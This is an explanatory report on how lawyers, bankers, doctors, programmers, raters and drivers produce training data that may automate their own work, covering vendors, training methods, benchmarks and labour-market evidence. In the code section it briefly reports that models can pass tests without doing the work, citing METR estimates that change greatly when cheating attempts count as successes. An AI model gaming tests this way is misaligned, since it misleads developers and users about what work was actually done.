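# Workers Who Produce the Training Data That Automates Their Own Jobs

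## Who buys expert training data, and what the experts hand over

Expert data consists of worked examples, judgements between rival answers, corrections and scoring guides that skilled professionals make to train or test artificial intelligence (AI) models. The main buyers are the companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The professionals include doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and screenwriters, and most work as hourly contractors. Employers also collect related data from drivers, call-centre agents and office staff as they do their normal work. In both cases, workers supply examples of the skill that earns them a living, and a model that learns that skill well enough may reduce what employers will pay for it.

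### One task from order to training run

Developers usually buy expert data from data vendors, which recruit experts, organise their work and sell the results. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco firm that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. The founders changed the business because so many AI developers asked for professionals to produce training data, according to a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

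Suppose a developer finds that its model gives poor advice on commercial leases and orders a few thousand examples of good advice from a vendor like Mercor. The vendor advertises for property lawyers. Mercor's applicants talk to an automated interviewer that asks questions tailored to their field, and staff then review the results, according to Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. Some buyers screen much harder. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of how well models do real professional tasks, OpenAI's researchers took only people with at least four years in their occupation and put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The recruits averaged 14 years of experience.

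Our lawyer signs a contract and joins a project that is probably already running. Dzieza's feature follows a contractor he calls Katya, who had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer before starting. She found hundreds of people doing the same job. According to the English extract reproduced in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, they wrote prompts that a user might type, then the ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client."

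For the lease project, the prompt might come from a shop owner who wants to leave a ten-year lease in its sixth year. The owner attaches the lease and asks what leaving will cost. The ideal answer is a two-page memo. The checklist, which the trade calls a rubric, assigns points to the memo's merits. An answer might earn five points for noticing that a later amendment changed the notice period and three for giving the correct penalty, but lose ten for citing a case that does not exist. The whole package can take several hours to prepare. A reviewer, perhaps a second lawyer, checks it and either returns it or approves it, and the vendor delivers the finished file to the developer.

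### How a model learns from the file

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Each part of the lawyer's package affects those numbers differently.

The memo is a **demonstration**, a worked example of a task done well. The training software adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the lawyer's words when given the lawyer's prompt. After enough such examples, the model tends to handle unfamiliar leases as the lawyers would, and to repeat any bad habits they share.

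A **preference comparison** takes less time. The lawyer reads two answers that a model wrote and marks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a **reward model**, a second model that scores answers. In the usual design, the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that the expert would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A one-point gap means 73 percent, and a two-point gap means 88 percent. The first model then writes large numbers of answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. When an expert corrects the model's draft, the edited text can serve both as a demonstration and as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original.

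With a **rubric**, a person or another model scores an attempt on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. Once the lawyer has written the criteria, software can grade thousands of attempts at the same problem without further help from the lawyer, which partly explains why developers will pay for several hours of work on a single question.

Much professional work consists of taking actions more than giving answers. To train models for this work, developers use a **training environment**, a simulated workplace or software program in which a model practises and receives a score. The model might have to find the lease in a mock filing system, update a mock client record and send an email. The outcome is checked by a program or against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the sequences of steps that succeeded. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had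 spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some researchers think such environments could partly replace human feedback, but somebody who knows the work still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

Developers use the same materials for testing. If they keep the lease problem out of training, they can use the rubric to score the finished model.

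### Why developers pay when so much text is free

The internet has many leases and plenty of writing about them, but much less on how a lawyer gets from a client's question to advice, such as which clauses the lawyer checked first, which promising argument failed, and which draft a senior partner sent back. Most of that is confidential or was never written down. No one has graded the public material either, so a model trained on it learns bad practice along with good.

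Part of what is missing is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that people can use but have not written down and often cannot fully put into words. SmarterArticles' *The Redundant Expert* (2026) gives the example of a banker who senses that a deal is wrong before she can say why. On that account, professionals were safe from automation because nobody could copy what they could not explain. Expert data partly gets around this obstacle. A lawyer can pick the better of two memos without being able to defend the choice, and a reward model can learn the pattern from thousands of such choices. A demonstration also carries tacit knowledge, in what the lawyer chose to put first or leave out. A rubric captures only what the expert manages to state, but people and programs with far less training can then apply it.

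In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Brendan Foody (2026), Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, writes that professional work needs two kinds of knowledge that no model starts with: how people do a task, and how a particular company does it, given its own systems, policies and standards. A hired lawyer can supply the first kind, but the second comes from the company's own staff and records.

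AI developers bought training data before they sought professionals to produce it. Earlier systems needed simple labels, such as boxes drawn around the motorcycles in a photograph, which low-paid workers supplied in bulk. Chatbots then created demand for people who could write helpful replies and rate a model's attempts. A person who knows less than the model about a question cannot easily correct its answer, so the work required more expertise as models improved. Fast Company Middle East reports that contractors helped models with high-school mathematics and fluency in various languages, and that vendors such as Invisible Technologies turned to more senior people, many of them with doctorates, as the models outgrew that help.

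A second reason was that professional work is hard to score automatically. Programming turned out to suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. According to Dzieza, AI companies set out to build the missing tests, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their field good. The main product has been rubrics.

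All the data described so far is commissioned, meaning that workers are paid specifically to produce it. By-product data consists of recordings, messages or keystrokes that people generate while doing an ordinary job and that are later used for training. The Social Science Research Council describes Amazon delivery drivers in the United States who must sign consent forms for in-van cameras to get the job. The drivers have no say in whether the results help to build three-dimensional maps for future vehicles, and they receive nothing extra if they do. Their job descriptions do not mention AI. Commissioned data is easier for workers to withhold. A lawyer can turn down a data project or put less effort into it, but a driver can hardly hide driving skill from the camera without driving worse.

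### The size of the trade

Most data vendors are private companies that publish no accounts, so any total for the market is a guess. More is known about Mercor, from its own announcements and from financial documents obtained by the news site The Information. 茄子 (2026) summarised those documents in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* and put Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors.

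Mercor grew quickly during those six months. Riley reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) that, according to Foody, annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $2 billion in June. If contractors still received two-thirds of revenue, they were earning about $3.7 million a day that month, compared with the figure of about $2 million on Mercor's website in January. The November funding round valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation.

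Mercor told Angelo that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States, and Dzieza reports the company's figure of about 30,000 people working in a given week. In November, Foody announced that more than five million experts in the network were "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Five million people sharing $3.7 million a day would each earn less than a dollar, so most of them must have signed up but not be currently working, which gives Mercor a large reserve of applicants for any one project.

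Several rivals sell similar data. Scale AI was long the largest, until Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025 and competing developers began to take their business elsewhere. Its customers had included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Surge AI is known for preference comparisons. Handshake, a job-search site for students and recent graduates, recruits through its university connections. Turing, like Mercor, started out placing software engineers. A smaller firm, micro1, supplies vetted professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) draws on records of more than 1,000 of these professionals, who on average earned more per hour from data work than from their main jobs.

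The vendors want to depend less on a handful of model developers. Mercor already lists the bank Citi as a client, and it forecasts that developers will provide under a third of its revenue by 2030. The rest would come from start-ups and ordinary large companies that want models trained on their own way of working. If that happens, more buyers of expert data will also be the experts' employers.

### Who takes the work, and why

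The most systematic portrait of these workers comes from Oxford Economics (2025), a survey of American data annotators that Scale published. About 84 percent held at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the wider workforce, and 94 percent had other professional or academic activities. Sixteen percent were looking for a job. The report presents the work as flexible extra income for educated people. As a vendor, Scale has an interest in presenting it that way, but the figures are plausible enough.

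Journalists have met more people who are struggling. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals between jobs after layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees adding a side income, and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find a job. Some of them train AI in the trade they have just lost. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques news articles written by AI, Futurism reports. Katya had moved from freelance journalism into content marketing for stability, but AI then took over much of that work as well. She was short of money and needed somewhere to live when a recruiter offered her a job training a model to do the same kind of work. She accepted and liked the job, but the client cancelled the project within days.

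A weak job market makes recruiting easier. According to a passage from Dzieza's feature quoted by beSpacific, Handshake found in August 2025 that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26 percent. In the same period, Handshake began steering job seekers towards AI training work.

Katya's case also complicates the idea of workers automating their own jobs. Her job was already gone, so she had little to lose by teaching a model to do it. Any harm from that work would fall mainly on copywriters who still had clients.

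### A new career, or the last stage of an old one

Foody calls data work "a new category of work." He argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because every occupation will need its own AI agents, which somebody has to train and test. He notes that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. In an earlier interview, which Angelo quotes, he described the opportunity as teaching models "what only humans know—judgment, nuance, and taste."

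Robert Wolfe of Rutgers University and Aayushi Dangol of the research organisation foundry10 have studied this way of talking. They collected X posts by five data vendors and their chief executives, along with transcripts of 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025, and sorted the statements by what the speakers said about the expertise of AI, people and institutions. The paper won the best paper award at CHIWORK 2026, a conference on computing and work. In the summary Rutgers published, Dangol concludes that the future the vendors describe "looks precarious" and resembles what lower-paid workers already know from other gig platforms. Wolfe worries about what will happen to people who spent years acquiring a skill if AI can reproduce it cheaply without them. The study is good evidence of what vendors tell the public. The executives' forecasts are weak evidence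 of what will happen to lawyers' incomes, because executives on podcasts are also speaking to investors, customers and possible recruits.

Longreads, introducing Dzieza's feature, calls the work exploitative and says it is designed to extract one profession's expertise before moving on to the next. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, objects to the non-disclosure agreements that discourage data workers from speaking about their conditions. It wants employers to treat them as skilled workers with a right to organise.

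Much of this disagreement is about whether new kinds of expert task will appear as fast as models master the old ones. If they do, the career Foody describes can last, at least for people who can keep switching to new tasks. Spending on human data has risen as models have improved, which gives him some support. That is less comforting for any particular worker. The money moved from people who drew boxes to people who could explain high-school algebra, and then to people with doctorates, and each move left the previous group with less to sell. A specialist in commercial leases cannot readily switch to another field when models get good at leases.

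*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same hiring, which is that the need for professionals may show why AI will not simply take over their jobs. Malone quotes Mary L. Gray, who co-wrote the book *Ghost Work*, on how little training technology researchers have in the social side of human life. The hiring shows that models lacked something when developers ordered the data, but not whether they will still lack it after being trained on that data.

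## Experts hired to write and grade examples: code, medicine, finance and data labelling

Programmers, doctors, bankers and data raters have all sold expert data to AI developers, but their trades have fared differently so far. Young programmers have found fewer jobs since 2022. American hospitals are short of radiologists and pay them far more than they did a decade ago. In banking and law, there are more forecasts of lost junior jobs than measurements of them. Data raters are the most direct case of workers training their own replacements, because at least one employer appears to have used their ratings to train a system meant to do the rating.

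### Code

When a programmer makes training data, the most valuable part is often a way to check the answer. A typical package contains a program with a known fault, a description of the fault, and a set of automatic tests, which are short programs that check whether the repaired software works as it should. The model edits the code and earns a reward if the tests pass. Nobody has to read the result, so the tests from one programmer's afternoon of work can score any number of attempts.

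A rubric or reward model can only estimate what a good lawyer would think of advice on a lease. With code, experts put much of their judgement into the tests at the start, and the AI developer needs less of it afterwards.

People still have to write tests that accept every correct solution, which is difficult. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a widely used set of real faults in open-source projects. The developers flagged 61 percent because the tests might reject a valid fix.

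Models can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the "time horizon" of leading models, meaning the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure robust, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on people deciding which passes were legitimate.

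Programmers are also paid to review code changes that a model has written. They accept, reject or rewrite each change, and when they rewrite one, the model's developer can use the two versions as a preference comparison. Reviewers catch problems that tests usually miss, such as working code that nobody else on the project could maintain. In a small 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model's changes passed the tests in 38 percent of cases, and none was ready to merge as submitted. That model is now several generations old, so the result is better evidence of what tests miss than of how often current models fall short.

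Current models do far more. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, reported that its April model scored 73.1 percent on an internal set of coding tasks that take a person a median of 20 hours, and it has released stronger models since. But models still do badly on harder tests. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced tasks from eleven fields, including software engineering, finance and law, on which the best model scored 12 percent at the start of November. Three weeks later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. They had obtained their 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers, so there is evidently still a market for programmers' expertise.

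*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of programmers' jobs, uses American payroll records. It found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by July 2025, with no similar fall among older developers. Pay changed much less than employment. The decline in employment coincided with the spread of AI coding tools, but also with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. To rule out trouble at particular companies, the researchers compared workers within the same firm, and young people in the occupations most exposed to AI still did worse.

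That makes AI a plausible cause of at least part of the decline. The payroll records don't show how much of any AI effect came from commissioned data and how much from the enormous amount of public code models also learned from, so a programmer who refused every data contract might have faced much the same job market.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, write that coding agents have already led programmers to spend less of their day writing code and more of it delegating and checking. Younger programmers would lose most from this change, because firms used to give juniors a lot of the writing, and checking somebody else's code takes experience that a 23-year-old mostly does not have yet.

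### Medicine

Radiologists were making training data long before chatbots. They mark where the disease is on a scan, or record that there is none, and software learns to connect patterns in the image with the label. Biopsies and later check-ups can correct some of the labels, so the software can learn from cancers the original radiologist missed.

Doctors write rubrics for grading chatbots' answers. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Answers gained points for advice such as telling a user to seek emergency care and lost points for dangerous advice. Another model applied the criteria. OpenAI published HealthBench as a test, but developers can use similar rubrics as a training reward.

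The HealthBench researchers also asked physicians to improve answers that models had written. The physicians' edits raised the average score of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from April 2025 models. This suggests that by 2025 a developer could gain little, on this measure, from paying physicians to polish ordinary answers. It does not mean that the models were better doctors, because doctors do not normally write chatbot replies and a rubric rewards thoroughness that a busy doctor might leave out.

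The evidence is better for imaging, where researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial with about 106,000 women attending breast screening. Half the women got Sweden's usual service, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images to help the radiologists. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups.

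Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12 percent less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was only to show that AI support was no worse. In interim results from the first 80,000 women, the AI group required about 46,000 readings and the other group 83,000, a 44 percent saving in labour.

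Demand for radiologists remains high, despite a technology that nearly halves the reading. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted otherwise in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015.

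Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading scans and the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI cut reading by 44 percent, as in the Swedish screening programme, it would save about 16 percent of a radiologist's working time. The saving in the United States is probably smaller, because the 36 percent is an American figure while the 44 percent comes from a programme in which two radiologists normally read each scan, which few American clinics do. A modest rise in the number of scans would use up the time saved. Insurers and regulators also still expect a doctor to sign off on the result.

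This doesn't protect radiologists indefinitely. The trial began in 2021 with much weaker software than is available now, and a health system that let AI read low-risk mammograms alone would save more. Those extra savings are still a forecast, although the shortage of radiologists has been measured.

### Finance and law

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported, in *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers' Workload*, that OpenAI had recruited more than 100 former investment bankers for a project called Mercury. They had worked at firms including JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Applicants spent about 20 minutes with an automated interviewer, then took a test on financial statements and another on building models. (A financial model, in this trade, is a spreadsheet that works out what a company or deal is worth under different assumptions.)

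Those who passed earned $150 an hour. Each wrote a plain-language request, like one a senior banker might send to a junior, and then built the spreadsheet that answered it, for transactions such as a stock-market listing or a restructuring. Each banker thus demonstrated a task that takes up much of a junior analyst's week. OpenAI expected about one spreadsheet a week, formatted to industry conventions, including percentages in italics. A reviewer sent back corrections, which the banker made before the spreadsheet went into OpenAI's systems.

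Six months later GPT-5.5 scored 88.5 percent on OpenAI's internal investment-banking modelling tasks. OpenAI did not say whether, or how much, the former bankers' work had contributed to that score. In September 2026 it began selling a version of its chatbot for the financial industry, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* presents as a tool for research, modelling and client-ready materials. By then it was also looking for an investment-banking expert to find valuable uses of AI in finance, in a post paying about $200,000 (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI is looking to hire a investment banking expert*).

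Other finance professionals mostly grade models' work. A Mercor advertisement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) sought financial advisers to audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's appetite for risk and plans retirement withdrawals, and to give feedback on its errors.

Lawyers write and refine rubrics, and models now help them. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) is a test with 1,346 tasks, including 215 in law and 244 in finance. A professional wrote each task and a reference answer, and a model then drafted the rubric. The professional reworked the draft into separate true-or-false checks, usually 15 to 40, and weighted each from 1 to 10. A second expert in the same field reviewed every line.

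#### What GDPval measures

OpenAI's GDPval test, whose recruitment the previous section described, is the most widely quoted measure of how well models perform in these professions. It tests finished models and is not training data.

The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and financial analysts, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. At least three experts reviewed each task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

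*GDPval* scores a model by showing its work and a human expert's, without labels, to another expert from the same occupation, who picks the better one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time, so even perfect work would lose some comparisons because experts' tastes differ.

When GDPval came out in 2025, experts rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of cases. Brand and Burnham put the top score in February 2026 at 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). GPT-5.5 reached 84.9 percent in April. Epoch AI, the research group where Burnham works, charts only wins by default, so its numbers are lower. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%…*, 2026), so the April figure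 probably understates what the best models can do now.

Scores on other tests have also risen. APEX-Agents, which Mercor built with bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, places each task in a set of files, many of them irrelevant. The best model passed 30 percent of the tasks in February. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent. Mercor had issued a new version of the test in between, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

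A model that scores 85 percent on GDPval may still be unable to do 85 percent of a lawyer's job, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, confidential information or talking to other people. Each request also spells out everything the model needs. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to less than half their length, so that it had to work out what mattered. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a model with a perfect score would speed up the execution of tasks and leave people with more planning, delegating and checking.

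The checking can use up most of the gain. On the public tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the expert's own working time, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but its work beat the human's only 39 percent of the time. With the model's help, the expert finished just 1.12 times as fast as without it.

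With GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent, the same formula makes the expert about 2.3 times as fast. This counts a tie as good enough and assumes the same few minutes of working time. A model that never failed would raise the figure only to 3.6, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. On tasks like these, one careful professional could do the work of two or three. Firms may well be tempted to check less, which would increase the saving.

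#### Forecasts and measurements

Whether firms then hire fewer people depends partly on how much more work clients order. Most of the available writing on this is prediction. Lucy (2026), in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*, warns that the product may threaten junior analysts. InvestmentNews cites a survey in which about three-quarters of senior leaders in financial advice expected AI-driven restructuring to hit junior roles hardest. Their expectations carry some weight because leaders decide whom to hire, but they have not yet made the cuts they were asked about.

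Researchers have mostly measured the use of AI. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar compared business departments and found that use of the company's most capable models tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven. A department that uses a model more may also be cutting staff or just getting more done.

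The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4 percent of American law students who graduated in 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. That count predates every AI model that has scored above 50 percent on GDPval, so it is little reassurance to people entering law school now.

### Data labelling

A data rater's job consists of judging what models produce, and every judgement is already in a form that a machine can learn from. Experts in the other trades sell data on the side or between jobs, and a model has to learn their whole occupation before it threatens their work.

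A worker who rates chatbot answers might follow written guidelines from her employer that define qualities such as accuracy and tone. She reads two answers, picks the better one and types a sentence explaining why. After some months, the developer has a large collection of answers, choices and reasons, produced under consistent rules.

The developer can turn this collection into an automatic grader in two ways. It can train a reward model on the verdicts, or it can give a capable general model the guidelines and a handful of examples that experts have scored, which requires far fewer ratings. *Xpertbench* uses the second method, giving the automatic judge experts' own assessments as worked examples.

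Next the developer compares the grader's judgements with people's, using answers that neither has seen before. People disagree with one another, so the grader isn't expected to match them every time. For GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers did not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, but a developer who needs a million judgements may accept slightly lower agreement to get them within hours at a fraction of the price.

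Google's own researchers had shown by 2023 that this could work for training as well as testing. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, trained one model to summarise text using human preferences and another using an AI model's preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither set of preferences 73 percent of the time, and the second model's 71 percent of the time, a difference too small to show that either was better. The researchers estimated that the AI's judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

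Once the grader is good enough, the developer can send it the routine cases and keep people for difficult cases, new kinds of task and spot checks. Fewer raters can then cover the same volume of work.

#### Google's contractors

The closest documented case involves GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied Google with raters for its Gemini models and for the AI summaries in its search results. Many had master's degrees or doctorates, and GlobalLogic called them "super raters". In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in WIRED (*Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*) that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 of them the month before. Internal documents she saw appeared to show that the company was using its raters to train an automatic rating system intended to replace them.

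The documents are good evidence that people rated answers, that their ratings went into a grader, and that somebody intended the grader to take over. They do not establish that the grader was finished by August, or that it was the reason for the dismissals. GlobalLogic told workers that the project was shrinking. The cuts also came during a dispute over pay and conditions, and two former raters complained to the federal labour board that the company had fired them for speaking up. Google said that GlobalLogic employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions.

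#### xAI

The cuts at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, were larger but had a different cause. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had dismissed at least 500 people from a data-annotation team of about 1,500. They were generalists, whose tasks ranged from transcription to judging videos. xAI told them it was moving to specialists in fields such as science, finance and medicine, and said it would expand that group tenfold. In the days before the cuts, managers had told staff to take tests that would help decide who stayed.

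By xAI's own account, it replaced its generalists with specialists, not with an automatic grader. The two explanations are related, because a developer needs generalists less once its model handles general matters well, but nobody has published evidence that a grader took over their work.

Khaleda Khan, a former xAI trainer, spoke to the Reuters Institute for *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. She joined xAI after spending four or five months looking for her first media job. She corrected transcripts of speech in a range of accents, improved Grok's Hindi and Urdu, and traced how the model came to invent facts about politics and crime. She wondered at the time whether she was helping to make her replacement, and she still does. xAI did not renew her contract after six months, but she does not say why in her account.

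Pay is uneven. Khan and another journalist, who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, earned more from training AI than from journalism, while two other journalists, in India and Germany, earned less. The cuts at xAI suggest that the jobs are moving towards specialists, which helps raters with expertise in a field such as chemistry. Raters whose main skills are clear writing and fact-checking have fewer options, and they are competing with models that have already learned much of both.

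### Why a rubric is sold once

The German journalist in that group, Bettina Blass, had noticed a sharp drop in writing assignments, which she blamed on AI. She then spent a year and a half with a start-up whose software turns press releases and police notices into news articles. The start-up paid her by the hour to write rules for the software, such as putting the most important facts first. She earns nothing more, no matter how many press releases the software applies them to.

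Rubrics work the same way. Suppose the property lawyer from the previous section spends six hours on a lease problem and its rubric at $100 an hour. The developer pays $600, and the lawyer usually keeps no rights in the result, so the developer can reuse it without permission. If the developer scores 20,000 attempts against the rubric, over several generations of model, the lawyer's work has cost three cents per attempt. The developer can also give the rubric to a model as an example for writing others, and then hire the next lawyer to correct the model's draft.

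A rubric loses its value for training as the model improves. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the software compares several attempts at one problem and makes the model more likely to do what the better attempts did. If every attempt gets full marks, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. For a task that the model passes with probability p, the variance in its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when it passes half the time and about 0.02 when it passes 98 percent of the time. At that point the developer needs a harder problem, but it can keep the old rubric to test whether later models have lost the skill.

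Demand for experts in a field depends on whether they can still find problems that matter to a customer and that the model gets wrong. By 2025, edits by HealthBench's physicians no longer improved ordinary answers, so a developer had little reason to buy more of them. Specialists in finance, law and software could still supply GDPx with tasks that the best model mostly failed in November 2026. Demand will probably fall first for simple demonstrations, then for routine comparisons once a grader agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other. Work on unusual cases should last longer, as should work in fields such as tax, where the right answer keeps changing.

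A profession can survive the end of demand for the data its members label. If developers stopped buying labelled mammograms, hospitals would still need radiologists, who spend most of their day on other work. Raters, however, are employed only for their judgements, so an automated grader that makes new ratings unnecessary also eliminates their jobs.

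## Workers recorded while doing their jobs: driving, call centres, factories and offices

Drivers, call-centre agents and office staff can supply training data without taking a data job. Their employers often already hold it as dashboard video, chat transcripts or logs of workers' clicks. To be useful for training, a record has to show the situation the worker faced and what the worker did next. Such a record is a demonstration, like the property lawyer's memo. If it also shows the outcome, such as whether the customer had to call again, the developer can pick out the demonstrations worth imitating.

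As with Amazon's in-van cameras, workers usually consent to recording as a condition of the job, and their ordinary wage covers both the work and the recording, so no one has to set a price for the data. The employer pays for cameras, storage and some sorting, but recording one more hour of work costs it almost nothing.

American law gives employers broad freedom to monitor work devices for security, training and evaluation, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Lemmy user ataraxya. Companies that wanted recordings of people using computers had usually relied on volunteers, some of them paid. WIRED said that using workplace monitoring to build such datasets appeared to be new.

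By-product data is cheap partly because so much of it is repetitive. An hour of driving on an empty motorway contains very little that isn't already in a model's training data, and a year of support chats includes bad answers as well as good ones. Developers therefore spend much of their effort finding the useful parts.

### Driving

A car set up for recording stores video of the road together with the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. Robotaxi companies add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the simplest method, a model predicts the driver's steering angle from a video frame, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual angles.

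In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia showed that a system could learn to steer from about 72 hours of recorded driving. They asked their drivers to pay attention but otherwise drive as usual. The recordings captured tacit knowledge, such as how to follow a bend, without anyone having to explain it.

Copying good drivers has a weakness, which is that good drivers rarely get into trouble. A model that drifts towards the kerb sees a view that hardly appears in its training data, so it is likely to make another mistake. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and goes wrong once in 10,000. If it recovers at once, it will make 0.1 bad decisions on average in a run of 1,000. If it never recovers, every decision after the first error is bad too, and the expected number is roughly

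ε × T² / 2 = 0.0001 × 1,000² / 2 = 50

where ε is the error rate and T the number of decisions. Nvidia's team dealt with this by mounting extra cameras to the left and right. Their images looked like the view from a car that had drifted, and the team paired them with the steering needed to get back to the centre of the lane.

Human interventions serve the same purpose. When a safety driver takes the wheel from a self-driving car, the recording shows both the model's mistake and how the driver corrected it. Developers also let models practise in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published research in which models trained by both imitation and simulated practice handled dangerous situations better than models trained by imitation alone. Ordinary driving records become less valuable as simulators improve, although developers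 still need them to make the simulated traffic realistic.

Some drivers are paid for recording. Robotaxi companies pay safety drivers and test drivers by the hour, usually through contractors. Hivemapper, a mapping company, rewards drivers with cryptocurrency for dashcam images. Tesla, by contrast, collects video from customers who agree to share it.

The effect on driving work is still hard to measure. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, those rides would take 200,000 hours of work a week, or about 5,000 full-time jobs. Some of the passengers would otherwise have walked or stayed at home, so the number of displaced jobs is probably lower. The loss is also unlikely to appear as layoffs, because drivers who work through an app wait longer between fares instead. Taxi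 drivers in the Chinese city of Wuhan complained of such waits in 2024, after Baidu's robotaxis arrived.

Trucking had changed less by then. In 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer back there at the truck maker's request. It ended the year with only a handful of driverless trucks, while the United States had roughly two million heavy-truck drivers.

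### Factories and households

A robot that folds shirts or packs boxes needs examples of hands at work, which the internet mostly lacks. Developers get them by having a person operate the robot remotely or by filming people from their own point of view.

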